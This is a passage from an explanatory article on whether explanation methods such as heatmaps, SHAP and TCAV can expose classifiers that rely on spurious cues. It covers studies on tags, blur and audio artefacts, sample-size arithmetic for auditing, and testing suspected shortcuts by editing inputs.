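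The horse classifier's heatmap might therefore have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had not used it. The edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier used the tag. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, but not LIME or occlusion, which measure how changing the input affects the prediction and may be less likely to highlight parts of the input that the model doesn't use.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

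In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can show someone that a model relies on a spurious cue they aren't looking for. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue changed more than 85% of its predictions of other labels to the label associated with the cue.

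Heatmaps highlighted the tag and stripes fairly well in images that contained them, but they tended to do this for sound classifiers too. They did not reliably reveal the blur. On images without the cue, the heatmaps of flawed and sound classifiers often differed, but an inspector who has only one model can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

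| Display | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, all three types of explanation lowered the flawed classifier's rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The rating fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a label depends on a concept the user names. TCAV can't reveal that a classifier relies on tags unless someone thinks to test for them.

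*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

### Why a tag is easier to spot than blur

A tag occupies a small area that has nothing to do with the label, so a highlight there looks suspicious. A blurred background is harder to recognise as the cue, because a highlight on it could mean the model is responding to the grass, its colour or its lack of detail. If the cue is the brightness of the whole picture, no area stands out.

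A model can still rely heavily on such a cue. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightened half of the vehicles. Classifiers trained on this set ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 97% of the time on similar photographs, but only 64% of the time when brightness no longer depended on the label. With four of the five methods, the attribution for brightness mostly reflected how bright the test image was, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

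In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted five kinds of cue in bird photographs, including watermarks, blur and changes in hue. They first assigned the labels at random, so a classifier could be accurate only by using the cue. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered area. Even SHAP, which did best, put only 69% there on average, even though that area covered 40% of the image. How well the methods detected a cue also depended on its type.

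In audio, too, some cues are brief and others last the whole recording. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), an explanation method was good at locating coughs that the researchers had planted in speech recordings. The sound of a particular microphone, however, is present throughout. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) discusses evidence from dementia detection that recording conditions can predict the label without any speech.

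Removing everything that should matter from an input can sometimes reveal a diffuse cue, though it doesn't identify the cue. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a study in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well certain models detected COVID-19. Those models must have been able to use something else in the picture.

### How many cases are enough?

If a flaw affects a share p of all cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one affected case is

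1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the branch distorts 2% of the lender's predictions. An officer who examines 20 random cases has a 33% chance of seeing an affected one (1 − 0.98²⁰). She would need to examine 149 cases for a 95% chance. One case was enough with the husky classifier because the flaw affected every case.

She may also fail to recognise the flaw when she sees it. If she notices it in half of the affected cases, p is effectively 1%. Her chance of finding it in 20 cases drops to 18%, and she needs 299 cases to reach 95%.

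Finding nothing wrong in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound. Even if the officer never misses a flaw, finding none in 20 cases rules out, at 95% confidence, only flaws that affect more than about 14% of predictions.

Concentrating on wrong predictions could improve the chances of finding that a model uses the wrong cues, but only if those cues cause errors. On PASCAL VOC, the source tag usually led to the correct label because the tagged photographs showed horses.

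Software can also examine every case and group similar explanations. A flaw affecting 2% of 5,000 cases would appear in 100 explanations, perhaps enough to form their own group. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a method called SpRAy, which sorted the heatmaps for horses into four groups, two of them focused on the tag. SpRAy also showed that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make pictures square, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps themselves.

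*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar idea to sound. The system extracts the audio segments that explain each prediction, uses AI models to describe them in words, and looks for recurring descriptions. It found, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide whether a recurring cue is a shortcut or a valid reason for the prediction.

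### Turning a suspicion into a test

Once the officer suspects the branch, she no longer needs to rely on random cases. She can look for cases where the suspected cue and the true label disagree, as *UNMASK* (2026) does for text classifiers. Suppose the model predicted "repay" for 60 of 200 past defaulters from the suspicious branch (30%), but for only 20 of 200 defaulters from other branches (10%). A standard test compares the two rates:

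z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ] = (0.30 − 0.10) / √[ 0.20 × 0.80 × (1/200 + 1/200) ] = 5

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two rates, n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, and r is the rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.64 would be significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But applicants from that branch may be more likely to have steady jobs, which could produce the same difference.

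Strong shortcuts leave few cases for this kind of comparison. For example, in a thousand of the newsgroup training texts described earlier, only about two would contain "Posting" and have the label "Christianity".

Editing avoids both problems. The officer can take a large random sample of applications, change only the branch in each, rerun the model and count how many labels change. As a control, she can swap two branches she has no reason to suspect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's faults need clear criteria for failure, so she should decide in advance what result would prove her wrong. If changing the branch alters the label for 40 of 2,000 applicants, the flaw affects about 2% of decisions, and the lender knows which 40 to review first.
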